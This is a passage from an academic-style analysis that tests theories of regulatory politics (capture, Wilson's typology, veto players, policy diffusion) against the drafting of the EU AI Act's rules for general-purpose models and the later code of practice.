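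In a master's thesis, *What Survives Legalisation?*, Lake (2026) analysed 326 papers that organisations sent to the European Commission during its 2020 consultation on AI. Lake used a computer program to pick out sentences that express beliefs, sorted them by theme, and grouped papers that emphasised similar themes. The six groups didn't match the usual division between industry and civil society. The largest, which put most emphasis on standards, certification and risk assessment, included papers from companies, universities, campaign groups and public authorities.

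Lake then measured how closely each group's mix of themes resembled the Commission's 2020 policy paper and the final AI Act. From the first document to the second, the resemblance fell most for the industry-oriented and innovation-oriented groups and least for the group concerned with technical governance. Lake concludes that legal drafting filters out ideas that officials can't turn into enforceable duties.

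The finding is weak evidence against the idea that companies dictated the Act. A policy paper can devote pages to innovation, but a regulation has to set out duties and supervisors, so the Act would have resembled the industry groups' papers less even if those groups had won every argument about how strict the duties should be. Lake acknowledges that the method can't show influence. The groups also share an emphasis without necessarily coordinating, so they may not be coalitions in Sabatier's sense.

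### Stigler and regulatory capture

Economists have usually started from financial interests. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". An industry can profit by directing the state's power to compel people, which no company lawfully has. It may seek subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, or fixed prices.

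Stigler expected industries to prefer barriers to entry over cash subsidies, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. His examples include the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. Voters tolerate such arrangements because each loses little and would have to spend time finding out about it. The companies stand to gain a great deal, so they organise and can offer parties money and campaign help.

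Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where railways carried freight over long distances, since trucks competed less with railways on long hauls. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point to another explanation for the same pattern. Thinly populated states have long railway hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people there, so a legislature that cared only about safety might have set the same limits.

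Carrigan and Coglianese also describe two developments after 1971 that Stigler had not foreseen. Within about a decade, the United States had removed much of its regulation of airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, although that regulation had protected existing companies. Meanwhile, environmental and consumer laws multiplied despite business opposition. Later economists revised the theory so that regulators could balance the support of several groups. That version is more realistic but harder to refute.

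Applied to frontier models, Stigler's theory predicts barriers to entry, such as licences that are hard for newcomers to get or exemptions for models already on sale. If a law has no such barriers and spares small developers, the theory's most specific prediction is wrong. A benefit to large companies wouldn't confirm the theory, because safety rules often have high fixed costs, which large companies can bear more easily. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports this argument from the economist Sam Peltzman, who gives the examples of drug approval and the American banking reforms of 2010. A rule can therefore favour the largest developers even if they fought it.

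### Wilson's four kinds of politics

James Q. Wilson, an American political scientist, thought capture theory was misguided as a general account. His 1980 book on nine regulatory agencies grew out of an effort to test the theory, according to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*. He argued that the kind of politics around a policy depends on who bears its costs and who enjoys its benefits.

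| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics, such as a telecommunications dispute between rival industries | Entrepreneurial politics, such as closing a tax loophole |
| **Costs spread widely** | Client politics, such as a harbour project that all taxpayers fund | Majoritarian politics, such as a general old-age pension |

Capture is what happens in the client cell. Three of the examples follow Stanford GSB's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001), a teaching slide.

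Frontier safety rules seem to belong under entrepreneurial politics. The costs fall on perhaps a dozen companies, which know what they stand to lose. Everyone shares the benefit, a lower chance of severe harm, but people can't notice receiving it. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 that such beneficiaries rarely organise because each person gets the benefit whether or not they helped obtain it. Wilson's scheme therefore predicts that frontier rules will rarely pass unless an entrepreneur rouses the public, usually with the help of a scandal.

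Environmental law in the United States shows how that can happen. Melnick's *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* describes how the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader labelled legislators' votes as for or against consumers, for reporters and election challengers to use. After he had roused the public several times, the threat of doing so again was usually enough. Environmental groups copied him by naming a "Dirty Dozen" of legislators with the worst records. A scandal makes this easier because it gives campaigners someone to blame. Niskanen Center's *Can Corporate Scandals Reinvigorate Democracy?* reports an argument that corporate scandals can turn opinions people already hold into political pressure.

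Such laws can pass under Wilson's theory. Contemporary Thinkers' *An Introduction to the Work of James Q. Wilson* calls entrepreneurial politics an unexpectedly powerful force in the United States between 1966 and 1994. For frontier models, his prediction would fail if several binding laws passed over the companies' opposition without a prior scandal. The condition about entrepreneurs is almost always met, since almost every bill has a sponsor who could count as one.

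It is also uncertain which cell a rule belongs in. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching chapter, replaces costs and benefits with the simpler question of whether supporters and opponents are organised, because politicians can change who bears the costs while they are writing a policy. If donors fund professional AI safety groups, both sides are organised, and the same bill would count as interest-group politics under the chapter's version. The weight of the duties matters too, because a law that requires companies to publish documents they already publish costs them little, and they may not fight it.

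Some safety laws do benefit a group with money at stake. Bruce Yandle calls the usual alliance "Baptists and bootleggers", because Baptists want the bars to close on Sundays for moral reasons and bootleggers want it because they sell more. Melnick thinks the bootleggers are normally the junior partner and rarely start the campaign. In Idaho they seem to have done more. Jacobson and her co-authors found that the trade association of bail insurers, who lose business when courts release defendants on the advice of software, was central to drafting the state's law and changing its text. Companies that sell audits could have a similar interest in a frontier law that requires them. If such a law passed mainly because of these companies, Wilson's scheme would explain it, but as a different kind of politics.

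### Veto players

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term "veto players" for actors whose consent is necessary for a policy change. His theory requires only a list of these actors, their preferences, and the result if they do nothing. It takes their preferences as given. Constitutions create some veto players, such as a president or a second chamber. Party politics creates others, such as a small party whose votes keep a government in office.

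Suppose policies lie on a line, where 0 is the status quo of no frontier safety rules and higher numbers mean stricter rules. The legislature's ideal policy is 6 and the governor's is 2, and each prefers whatever is closer to its ideal. The status quo is 2 steps from the governor's ideal, so the governor gains from any bill less than 2 steps away, meaning one between 0 and 4.

| Bill | Distance from governor's ideal | Distance from legislature's ideal | Result |
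|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | Governor signs |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Governor is indifferent |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | Governor vetoes, and policy stays at 0 |

The legislature does best by sending a bill just below 4. If it insists on 6, it gets nothing, although it would have much preferred 3 to no law. California's two bills look like this example, since the first was vetoed and a weaker one was signed a year later.

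The simple model implies that vetoes should never happen, because a legislature that knew the governor's ideal would not send a bill at 6. A veto therefore means that legislators misjudged the governor or preferred a public refusal to a weak law. Records from before the vote could show which explanation is right, for instance if the sponsor rejected amendments that the governor's office had requested.

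The governor no longer affects the outcome if at least two-thirds of the members in each chamber have ideals above 3, because they prefer 6 to 0 and can override the veto. Adding a second chamber with an ideal of 1 would make the bill at 3 fail, because that chamber accepts only bills between 0 and 2. If its ideal were −1, because it wanted to stop anyone from regulating AI, no safety bill could pass.

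An accident can change which bills the governor will sign, even if nobody's ideal policy changes. Suppose models become more dangerous, so having no law now amounts to −2 on the scale. The governor's ideal is 4 steps from that, so the governor prefers any bill between −2 and 6 to no law. The governor would now sign a bill just below 6, but would not have done so before.

In Tsebelis's theory, policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferred policies move further apart. An extra veto player whose preferred policy lies between those of the others makes no difference, so simply counting veto players can mislead. In a 1999 study of labour laws in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991, Tsebelis found that governments passed fewer significant laws when their member parties were further apart. The theory's main strengths are that it explains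 why policy stays the same, which most theories of the policy process handle badly, and that it can give a prediction before the vote if the researcher knows the players' positions.

The actors' positions are hard to know. Researchers often infer what a governor wants from what the governor signs, which makes the theory impossible to disprove. They need instead to place each actor using earlier speeches, votes or negotiating letters. The theory would then be wrong if a law passed that a veto player had ranked below having no law. It would also lose support if laws were no weaker where veto players were further apart. The theory doesn't explain who moved the legislature to 6, and a single line can't represent a bill that is strict on audits but lenient on fines.

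The theory also applies to repeal. The disagreement that stops Congress from passing a frontier safety law should also make it hard for Congress to preempt the states' laws. In the EU, an amendment that weakens the AI Act needs the same approvals as the Act did.

### Diffusion between governments

The theories so far treat each government as acting on its own. In a 1990 study of state lotteries, Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry put a government's internal politics and its neighbours' policies into one statistical model. They estimated the probability that a state without a lottery would adopt one in a given year. That probability depended on the state's finances, its election calendar and the number of neighbouring states that already had lotteries.

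In 2008 Charles Shipan and Craig Volden distinguished four reasons why one government might follow another. They found evidence for all four in a study of smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. The effect of imitation faded sooner than the others did.

| Mechanism | Why a government follows | What it would look like for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | The policy seems to have worked elsewhere | States wait for results, then adopt the parts that worked |
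| Competition | It fears losing business or revenue to a rival | States weaken or delay rules to attract developers |
| Imitation | It wants to resemble a larger or admired government | States copy a whole text quickly, including parts that suit them badly |
| Coercion | A higher government requires or punishes a choice | Congress preempts state laws or attaches conditions to money |

A state that copies a safety law before the original has taken effect can't have learned whether it prevents harm, so the copying isn't learning in the strict sense. Its politicians may have learned that a governor can sign such a law without losing support, which is useful to them but isn't evidence about safety.

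Competition between states may be weaker over frontier AI safety rules than over taxes. A developer can escape a tax by moving its headquarters, but not a safety law that covers every large developer offering a model in the state. Legislators may still worry that developers will leave, especially where they hope to attract data centres.

Governments can also follow a large market's rules without being persuaded. In the "Brussels effect", companies apply EU rules worldwide because separate versions of a product cost too much, and other governments then adopt similar rules. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* found that it was too soon after the AI Act's adoption to tell whether the Act had set a global standard.

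The strongest argument for diffusion is that similar laws appear close together in time and use similar words. The standard objection is that governments may be responding separately to the same cause. Three states, for example, might each have reacted to the same new models or the same lobbyists. Shared wording is better evidence of copying than shared timing, particularly when an odd definition or a drafting mistake reappears, though one advocacy group could have supplied the draft to every state. The diffusion explanation would fail if the later legislators had drafted their bills before the first law existed, or if their texts had nothing distinctive in common.

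### Evidence that would separate the theories

These theories often make similar predictions about whether a law will pass, but differ more about its content. Suppose a legislature weakens a bill after a veto. The veto-player model implies only that the new bill will be closer to the governor's ideal. Advocacy coalition theorists would expect the sponsors to give up secondary points and keep the central duty, whereas a theory of capture implies that the provisions most costly to companies will be cut first. If legislators dropped a costly audit requirement and kept a cheap duty to publish documents, capture would explain the choice well. If they kept the audits and raised the threshold at which the law applies, the coalition framework would explain it better, so long as the researcher had classified audits as core beforehand.

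If the largest developers all wanted Congress to preempt state laws and it still failed to do so, that would count against capture and fit the veto-player model. If Congress did pass a preemption bill, it would be an example of coercion in diffusion research and of the higher-jurisdiction exception in the coalition framework, but neither theory explains why Congress would have passed it.

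## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, 2021 to 2024

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, dated 21 April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models, but the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 has a chapter on them. A common explanation is that legislators reacted to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Several drafts from before and after the release are public, so readers can check this explanation against the dates and see which provisions changed after companies or governments objected.

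### Drafts before ChatGPT

The Commission proposed to regulate AI according to its use. Strict requirements would apply to developers of software for screening job applicants but not to developers of spam filters, and a few uses would be illegal. A system's category depended on the purpose its provider intended. A model that can translate, write code and answer medical questions has no single intended purpose, so it was unclear who would be responsible if another company built it into hiring software.

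Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and others pointed out this gap during the public consultation of August 2021. Uuk heads the institute's European policy work and helped shape the eventual rules, so he has some interest in dating the warning early. The Council's documents support his account of the general sequence of events.

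The Council presidency rotates among member states every six months, and the country holding it drafts the compromise texts. Slovenia's was the first presidency to address general-purpose AI. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a progress report of 22 November 2021, describes a new title on the subject, under which whoever gave such a system an intended purpose and put it on the market would count as its provider and carry the duties. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the accompanying recital, according to which selling a general-purpose system should not by itself trigger any obligation. The first separate treatment of general-purpose AI therefore exempted its original developers.

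The French presidency reversed this in its draft of 13 May 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). If a general-purpose system could have high-risk uses, its provider would have to meet several of the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data, technical documentation and robustness. The provider would check its own compliance, keep the documentation for ten years, and give companies building on the system the information they needed. Small and medium-sized firms were exempt, as was any provider that in good faith ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions and had no good reason to expect misuse. The presidency justified the change as a fair division of responsibility between suppliers of general systems and the firms that build on them, and did not mention dangerous abilities.

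Under the Czech presidency, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) would still apply some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. The Commission would decide how in a later implementing act, a detailed rule that it adopts under the member states' supervision. National ambassadors approved this text on 18 November 2022 and ministers adopted it on 6 December, both unanimously.

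BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, complained before the ministers' vote that broad regulation of general-purpose systems went against the Act's risk-based approach.

| Date | Text or event | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No specific rules |
| November 2021 | Slovenian draft | No duties for the original developer as such |
| May 2022 | French draft | Some high-risk requirements if the system could have high-risk uses |
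| 18 November 2022 | Council position agreed | Similar requirements, with details left to the Commission |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Duties on developers of "foundation models", whatever the use |
| 28 November 2023 | Spanish draft | Duties on all general-purpose models, and more on those with systemic risk |
| December 2023 | Political deal | The same two tiers, with changed duties and a lower computation threshold |

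### What ChatGPT changed

The claim that ChatGPT put general-purpose AI on the EU's agenda fails the hoop test, because three official drafts had already covered the subject before ChatGPT was released. The member states' ambassadors agreed the last of these drafts twelve days before the release.

The Council's drafts from before ChatGPT covered general-purpose *systems*, and only because someone might put them to a high-risk use. The final Act regulates the *models* themselves, and it adds a category for dangers that come from a model's abilities rather than from any one use.

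Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting at the Commission, has given two accounts. Samila's *Artificial intelligence in Europe* reports a summer 2024 interview in which he said that the proposal had no rules on foundation models and that Parliament and the Council introduced some because of ChatGPT. This could be true of Parliament, but not of the Council's text of November 2022. In a 2025 newspaper interview, reported in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*, he said that the Council was a week from finishing its draft when ChatGPT appeared, which matches the documents. He also blamed alarm and time pressure for a badly made law and wanted much of it undone, so he had a motive to stress how sudden the change was.

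Members of Parliament had also begun debating general-purpose AI before ChatGPT was released. *Byte by byte*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, dates their debate to the summer of 2022. ChatGPT intensified it. In March 2023 the two members leading the work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed classifying systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, replied that this would cover many harmless activities.

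ChatGPT also does not appear to have sped up the law. In November 2022 the Council expected the responsible parliamentary committees to vote in the first quarter of 2023. They voted in May, and the full Parliament voted on 14 June. The delay may have had other causes, but the dates give no evidence of acceleration at that stage.

ChatGPT was an unusual focusing event. It was sudden and very visible, with an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023 (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*), but there were no identifiable victims for whom legislators had to act. Politicians could learn about it by using it, and OpenAI's lobbyists demonstrated it to them in meetings.

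The European Parliament's narratives about AI remained largely unchanged even after ChatGPT's release, according to a study by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer of parliamentary documents from 2020 to 2024. Throughout, the documents portrayed actors positively, expressed confidence that politicians could govern AI, and called for coordinated regulation. *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the German internet research institute CAIS, summarises the study.

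This is good evidence against a sudden reversal of the policy image within Parliament, but weaker evidence about agenda-setting, because members can spend far more time on a subject while telling the same story about it. They can also change the provisions without changing the story, as they did in June 2023. Alarm was easier to find elsewhere. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and that September the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, raised the possibility of human extinction from AI in her annual speech.

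Kajava, Öhman and colleagues (2025), in *Post-GPT Policy*, used language-processing software and close reading to study how EU policy documents and press articles discussed risk around the time of ChatGPT and the Act. They found that these texts emphasized cybersecurity, education, unequal access to computing power, and the effects of risks that occur at scale, a concern close to the final Act's idea of systemic risk. The study is more useful for learning what concerned officials than when those concerns began.

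The evidence suggests that ChatGPT changed how legislators handled a subject they had already taken up. Without it, the Act would probably have contained something like the Council's text, with duties tied to high-risk uses and the details left until later. It is harder to say how much of the change came from ChatGPT itself, because GPT-4, the more capable model that OpenAI released in March 2023, and the open letter both came out before Parliament had settled its position.

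### Parliament's text and the November breakdown

Parliament dropped the idea of treating all general-purpose systems as high-risk. It introduced a category of foundation models, a term from a Stanford paper for models trained on broad data that others can adapt to many tasks, and set duties that varied by type. General-purpose systems as such had the lightest duties. Developers of foundation models had to demonstrate how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate content also had to disclose that the content was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Bommasani, Hau and colleagues note in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* that the duties were the same for every foundation-model provider, large or small.

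The idea of a stricter tier of rules for the most capable models came up during the trilogues. By October 2023 negotiators were considering external vetting and independent audits for "very capable" foundation models. By 24 October they had held four trilogues and settled some of the less controversial parts of the Act, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a note for the ambassadors.

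On 10 November, French and German representatives said they wanted the provisions on foundation models withdrawn, and Parliament's side left the meeting early. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he would have put the Act's chances that day at 0% to 10%. By the following Wednesday, his estimate was back to 50%.

Italy joined France and Germany in a joint paper circulated on 18 November. According to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, the three governments argued that the risks lay in the applications of AI and not in the technology itself. They proposed that developers of foundation models follow a code of conduct, publish technical information about their models, including the results of bias studies, and face sanctions only after repeated breaches. A European body would draw up guidelines. The governments called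 this mandatory self-regulation. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) objected that nothing is mandatory without enforcement, and that the proposal would pass the costs of compliance to the many smaller firms and public bodies that adapt the models.

Agence Europe called the paper a U-turn, which is only partly fair. The three governments had voted for the Council's 2022 position, which focused on systems and their uses, as they now wanted. But that position would have led to binding requirements.

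Spain, which held the presidency, responded with a new draft on 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The draft kept legal duties on models and added codes of practice as a way to comply with them. It classed a model as having systemic risk if its developer had used more than 10^26 operations to train it or if it had at least 10,000 business users in the EU. Ambassadors were due to discuss the draft on 1 December, but Agence Europe's *'AI Act', Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that its approach still lacked French, German and Italian support.

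### Why three large states could not stop the rules

France, Germany and Italy had about 47% of the EU's population, enough to deny the Act a qualified majority on the population criterion. But the EU treaty also requires a blocking minority to include at least four governments, so the three could not block the Act alone. Support from any other government, even Malta's, would have been enough.

The three therefore had no formal veto, but they were close enough to one for Spain to take them seriously. Governments in the Council also prefer agreement to outvoting three of the largest members, particularly on a law those members will have to help enforce.

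Parliament did have a veto, and its negotiators had just shown they might use it. If the three governments had blocked the chapter on models, there would probably have been no Act at all before the European elections of June 2024, and then a new Parliament and a new Commission. All three had supported the Act as a whole in 2022, and they wanted other things from it, including wider exceptions for police use of facial recognition. In the veto-player model, veto players accept more bills when the result of passing nothing is worse for them, and the prospect of losing the whole law probably made the three governments more willing to accept the chapter.

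The deadline put pressure on Parliament too. Tudorache described 6 December, the date of the next trilogue, as the last date. Benifei said the EU felt an urge to agree, and mentioned the American executive order, Britain's safety summit and the G7's code of conduct. In mid-November he had suggested that the institutions might break the deadlock by leaving details to a body set up later, although he didn't like the idea. Negotiators who badly want a law within the month are in a weak position to insist on strict duties.

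The two sides could also trade concessions across several subjects. Tudorache described facial recognition, the division of enforcement between Brussels and national authorities, and foundation models as linked problems that the negotiators had to solve together. They reached a deal on 8 December after about 36 hours of talks. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, and the member states approved it on 21 May.

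### The final duties and the threshold

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to developers who build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models have only the last two duties unless the model has systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce their risks, report incidents and keep them secure.

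Mazzini told Samila that negotiators had to find a dividing line between the two tiers very quickly, and that computation was the only somewhat clear criterion. He said President Biden's order of October 2023 had played a key role in their thinking. The drafts support his account, since Spain's threshold of 10^26 matched the one in the American order, then only four weeks old.

The deal was partly stricter and partly looser than Spain's draft. Negotiators cut the threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^25, so that it covered models already on the market. The higher threshold would probably have covered none, although the draft's test based on business users might have. Negotiators also limited the duty to evaluate models, which had applied to every general-purpose model, to those with systemic risk. The number of business users became one of the factors the Commission may consider when it designates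 a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

Bommasani and colleagues counted 25 requirements. Most require companies to disclose information, nearly always to authorities or other companies, and only the training summary has to be public. Parliament's text had put more weight on public disclosure, but the maximum fine rose from 2% of worldwide turnover in that text to 3% in the final Act.

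### What the lobbying evidence can prove

Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings on AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with researchers. These counts put the corporate share at 87%, but Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) gives it as 78%. Members of Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with industry. The busiest month was March 2023, when Parliament's leading negotiators were discussing duties for general-purpose AI. The group collected the parliamentary records in October and identified meetings by words in their titles, so it will have missed some.

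Either way the imbalance is large, but meetings measure access, not influence. Officials have reasons to talk to an industry they regulate even if they plan to refuse its requests. A better test of influence is to compare what companies and governments asked for with the Act.

| Request | Who made it | Result in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate uses and not models | OpenAI, Microsoft, Aleph Alpha, later the French, German and Italian governments | Refused |
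| A code of conduct in place of legal duties | The three governments | Partly granted: a code is one way to comply with binding duties |
| No sanctions at first | The three governments | Partly granted: fines can start only a year after the duties do |
| Duties only for the most capable models | Microsoft, October 2023 | Mostly granted: other models have four light duties |
| No special tier for advanced models | Google, October 2023 | Refused |
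| No reference to independent experts | Microsoft | Granted: the Act does not require outside audits |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Partly granted: a general summary |

Companies got much of what they wanted on the details but lost on the largest question, whether the law would cover models at all. The lack of an audit requirement is probably the clearest success for the large American developers, since negotiators were discussing one in October and Microsoft had specifically opposed it. Other explanations are possible, though, because the US government had also asked for experts to be less independent, and few organisations in 2023 could have audited a frontier model.

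The European companies may have mattered more. Mistral, a French developer founded in the spring of 2023, had 22 employees when Corporate Europe Observatory described its access to officials. It met the head of the Commission's digital department little more than two months after it was founded. Its main lobbyist, Cédric O, was France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022, and President Macron invited the company to dinner. Between June and November 2023, the German developer Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz. The company argued in its lobbying papers that the law should cover only the applications of AI, and the German government came to the same view.

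The government seems to have adopted the company's argument, but it could also have taken it from Microsoft, OpenAI or BusinessEurope, which had used it earlier, or from the Commission's 2021 proposal, which was based on the same principle. The German economy ministry also had its own reasons. An internal memo from April 2023 recommended that the ministry make itself visible on AI because of the press coverage.

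France is the stronger case for influence. Its presidency wrote the first draft with duties for general-purpose AI, and O called for more regulation when he was in office. A year and a half later, when France had a developer, Mistral, to protect and O was working for it, the government opposed binding rules on models. But a presidency drafts on behalf of the whole Council, so the 2022 text may not have been what the French government wanted. Parliament's rules also went further than the French draft. It still seems likely that Mistral's existence changed the French position, with or without the lobbying.

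Mistral's director said afterwards that the Act was perfectly manageable, and Aleph Alpha's said it was fine. Bommasani and colleagues reported in August 2024 that eight models from seven developers, including Mistral Large, had probably passed the threshold, so if the two companies had secured an exemption, Mistral's was short-lived.

Firms in general had not opposed regulation. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analysed 505 submissions to the Commission's 2020 consultation, in which organisations rated the importance of six mandatory requirements, such as human oversight, from 1 to 5. Businesses gave an average rating of 4.18, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions, 4.72 for non-governmental organisations and 4.76 for others, such as trade unions and public authorities. Technology firms' ratings did not differ statistically significantly from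 those of other firms. The gap between business and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

These answers came before the debate on foundation models, and ticking "important" on a questionnaire about general principles commits a respondent to little. Even so, they make it hard to describe the Act as imposed on a hostile industry. Firms and campaign groups disagreed about how strict the rules should be, and disagreed more sharply once the rules became specific. The wider gap in countries with strong AI sectors also fits how France and Germany later acted.

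### How the theories do

The multiple streams framework explains why a provision that interested few people in 2022 became the hardest issue of 2023, but it explains the origin of the duties less well. Documentation, risk management and cooperation with other developers were in the French draft, so these solutions existed before ChatGPT's release created the problem, as the framework expects. But negotiators added the systemic-risk tier and the computation threshold in the last months, long after the policy window opened. This fits Øvald's revision of the framework better, in which politicians first commit themselves to act and negotiators then write much of the law. ChatGPT's release also does not look like the sort of problem that threatens a government's re-election, and the elections mattered because they set a deadline.

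Punctuated equilibrium theory correctly predicts that those who lose in one venue will turn to others. After companies lost the argument over models in Parliament in June, they turned to the Commission, where meetings on AI peaked in June and July, and to national capitals. The theory also predicted that large new duties would follow a change in the issue's image and the arrival of new institutions. But the image in parliamentary documents hardly changed, and the main new institution, the AI Office, resulted from the negotiations rather than causing them. This is a fairly serious failure for a theory about the role of images, unless the change that mattered took place in the press and among ministers.

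One disagreement lasted through the whole period, as the advocacy coalition framework would predict. It was over whether the law should cover only uses of AI or models as well, and neither side persuaded the other. Parliament kept its main demand, binding duties on models, and gave way on audits, public disclosure and how companies could comply. This fits well with Sabatier's account, in which allies give up secondary points first. But France switched sides within eighteen months, and O did so when he changed jobs, whereas the framework treats beliefs as more durable.

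Stigler's theory of capture fails on its most specific prediction, because the Act has no licence or other barrier that protects existing developers, and its rules are lightest for smaller ones. A looser version, in which companies weaken a law they can't prevent, fits the table of requests, but almost any bargaining would produce some concessions like these.

In Wilson's scheme, rules with concentrated costs and widely spread benefits should need a scandal, and there wasn't one. Perhaps the fame of ChatGPT had the same effect. The benefits may also have been less widely spread. From May 2022 the drafters justified the duties partly as help for companies that build on other people's models, which would make this a dispute between two parts of industry. The evidence for that is mixed, since some 150 European companies, including likely customers of model developers, signed a letter in June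 2023 against the heavier rules. Global competition, one explanation Justo-Hanani considered for the Act's early years, explains the three-country paper but not Parliament's decision to add duties.

Only diffusion explains the computation threshold in Spain's draft, which matched the one in the American order. Mazzini confirmed the order's influence. The EU then chose a different threshold, so diffusion explains why the EU used computation as a measure but not the final figure. It also doesn't explain the drafts of 2021 and 2022, when there was no comparable foreign rule to copy.

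The veto-player model best explains the outcome in December 2023. On the day before the last trilogue, a researcher could have known that Parliament's consent was necessary, that the three governments were one government short of a blocking minority, and that all sides would probably lose the Act if the talks failed. These facts implied a weaker law more strongly than no law, although Zenner had recently given even odds. The model does not explain why France's preferences had changed. And a single scale of strictness can't represent a bargain that lightened the duties on most models but lowered the threshold for the strictest duties to a tenth of Spain's figure.

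## How the EU rules held up after adoption: the code of practice and the 2026 amendment

The AI Act left much of the detail of its model duties to a code of practice, so companies that had lost the argument in 2023 could press for weaker duties while experts wrote the code. They could also ask legislators to postpone the duties. They gained fairly little from either approach on general-purpose models, but the Act's rules on high-risk uses held up less well.

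### Writing the code

The AI Office opened the drafting of the code on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of nearly 1,000 participants from developers, industry, civil society and universities, according to Agence Europe's *EU AI Office launches work on its code of practice*. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text and took comments from the other participants, according to the Commission announcement reproduced in Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The experts wrote three drafts and finished on 10 July 2025, about two months late. The model duties began to apply on 2 August, so companies had three weeks with the final version.

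The main dispute over the drafts concerned which risks a company had to assess. The first draft's list of systemic risks included large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, companies had to assess four risks in every case: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Seven members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. The final code partly reversed this change. Signatories must always assess the four risks and also work out whether their model poses others, including risks to fundamental rights.

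This was probably a gain for developers. It also has a more innocent explanation, which is that evaluators can test whether a model can help someone make a bioweapon far more easily than they can measure its effect on democracy. The catastrophic risks stayed in the code throughout.

### What the safety chapter requires

The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. Under it, a signatory writes a framework that states in advance how much risk it will accept. Before releasing a model, it evaluates the model, compares the results with those limits, and sends the AI Office a report. It also protects the model against theft and reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines, the shortest being two days.

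Signatories must also let independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Negotiators had omitted outside audits from the Act in 2023, as Microsoft wanted. The return of outside evaluation in the code, even with exceptions, suggests that the implementation stage does not reliably favour companies.

The code is voluntary, however. The Commission promises that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* stresses that the code adds no obligations to those in the Act.

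### Who signed

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the code of practice. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a web page that the European Commission updates, lists 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Aleph Alpha, which had argued in 2023 that the law should not cover models at all.

xAI signed only the code's safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the code, arguing that it went beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories. The Act still binds all of these companies if they offer their models in the EU.

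The signatures are weaker evidence of acceptance than they seem, because several of the largest developers were already publishing safety frameworks and the safety chapter may have required little change from them. xAI's choice suggests that at least one developer objected more to the copyright chapter.

### The campaign for a delay

On 3 July 2025, a week before the code came out, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years. Their request covered the model duties, due to start the next month, and the rules on high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The Commission refused.

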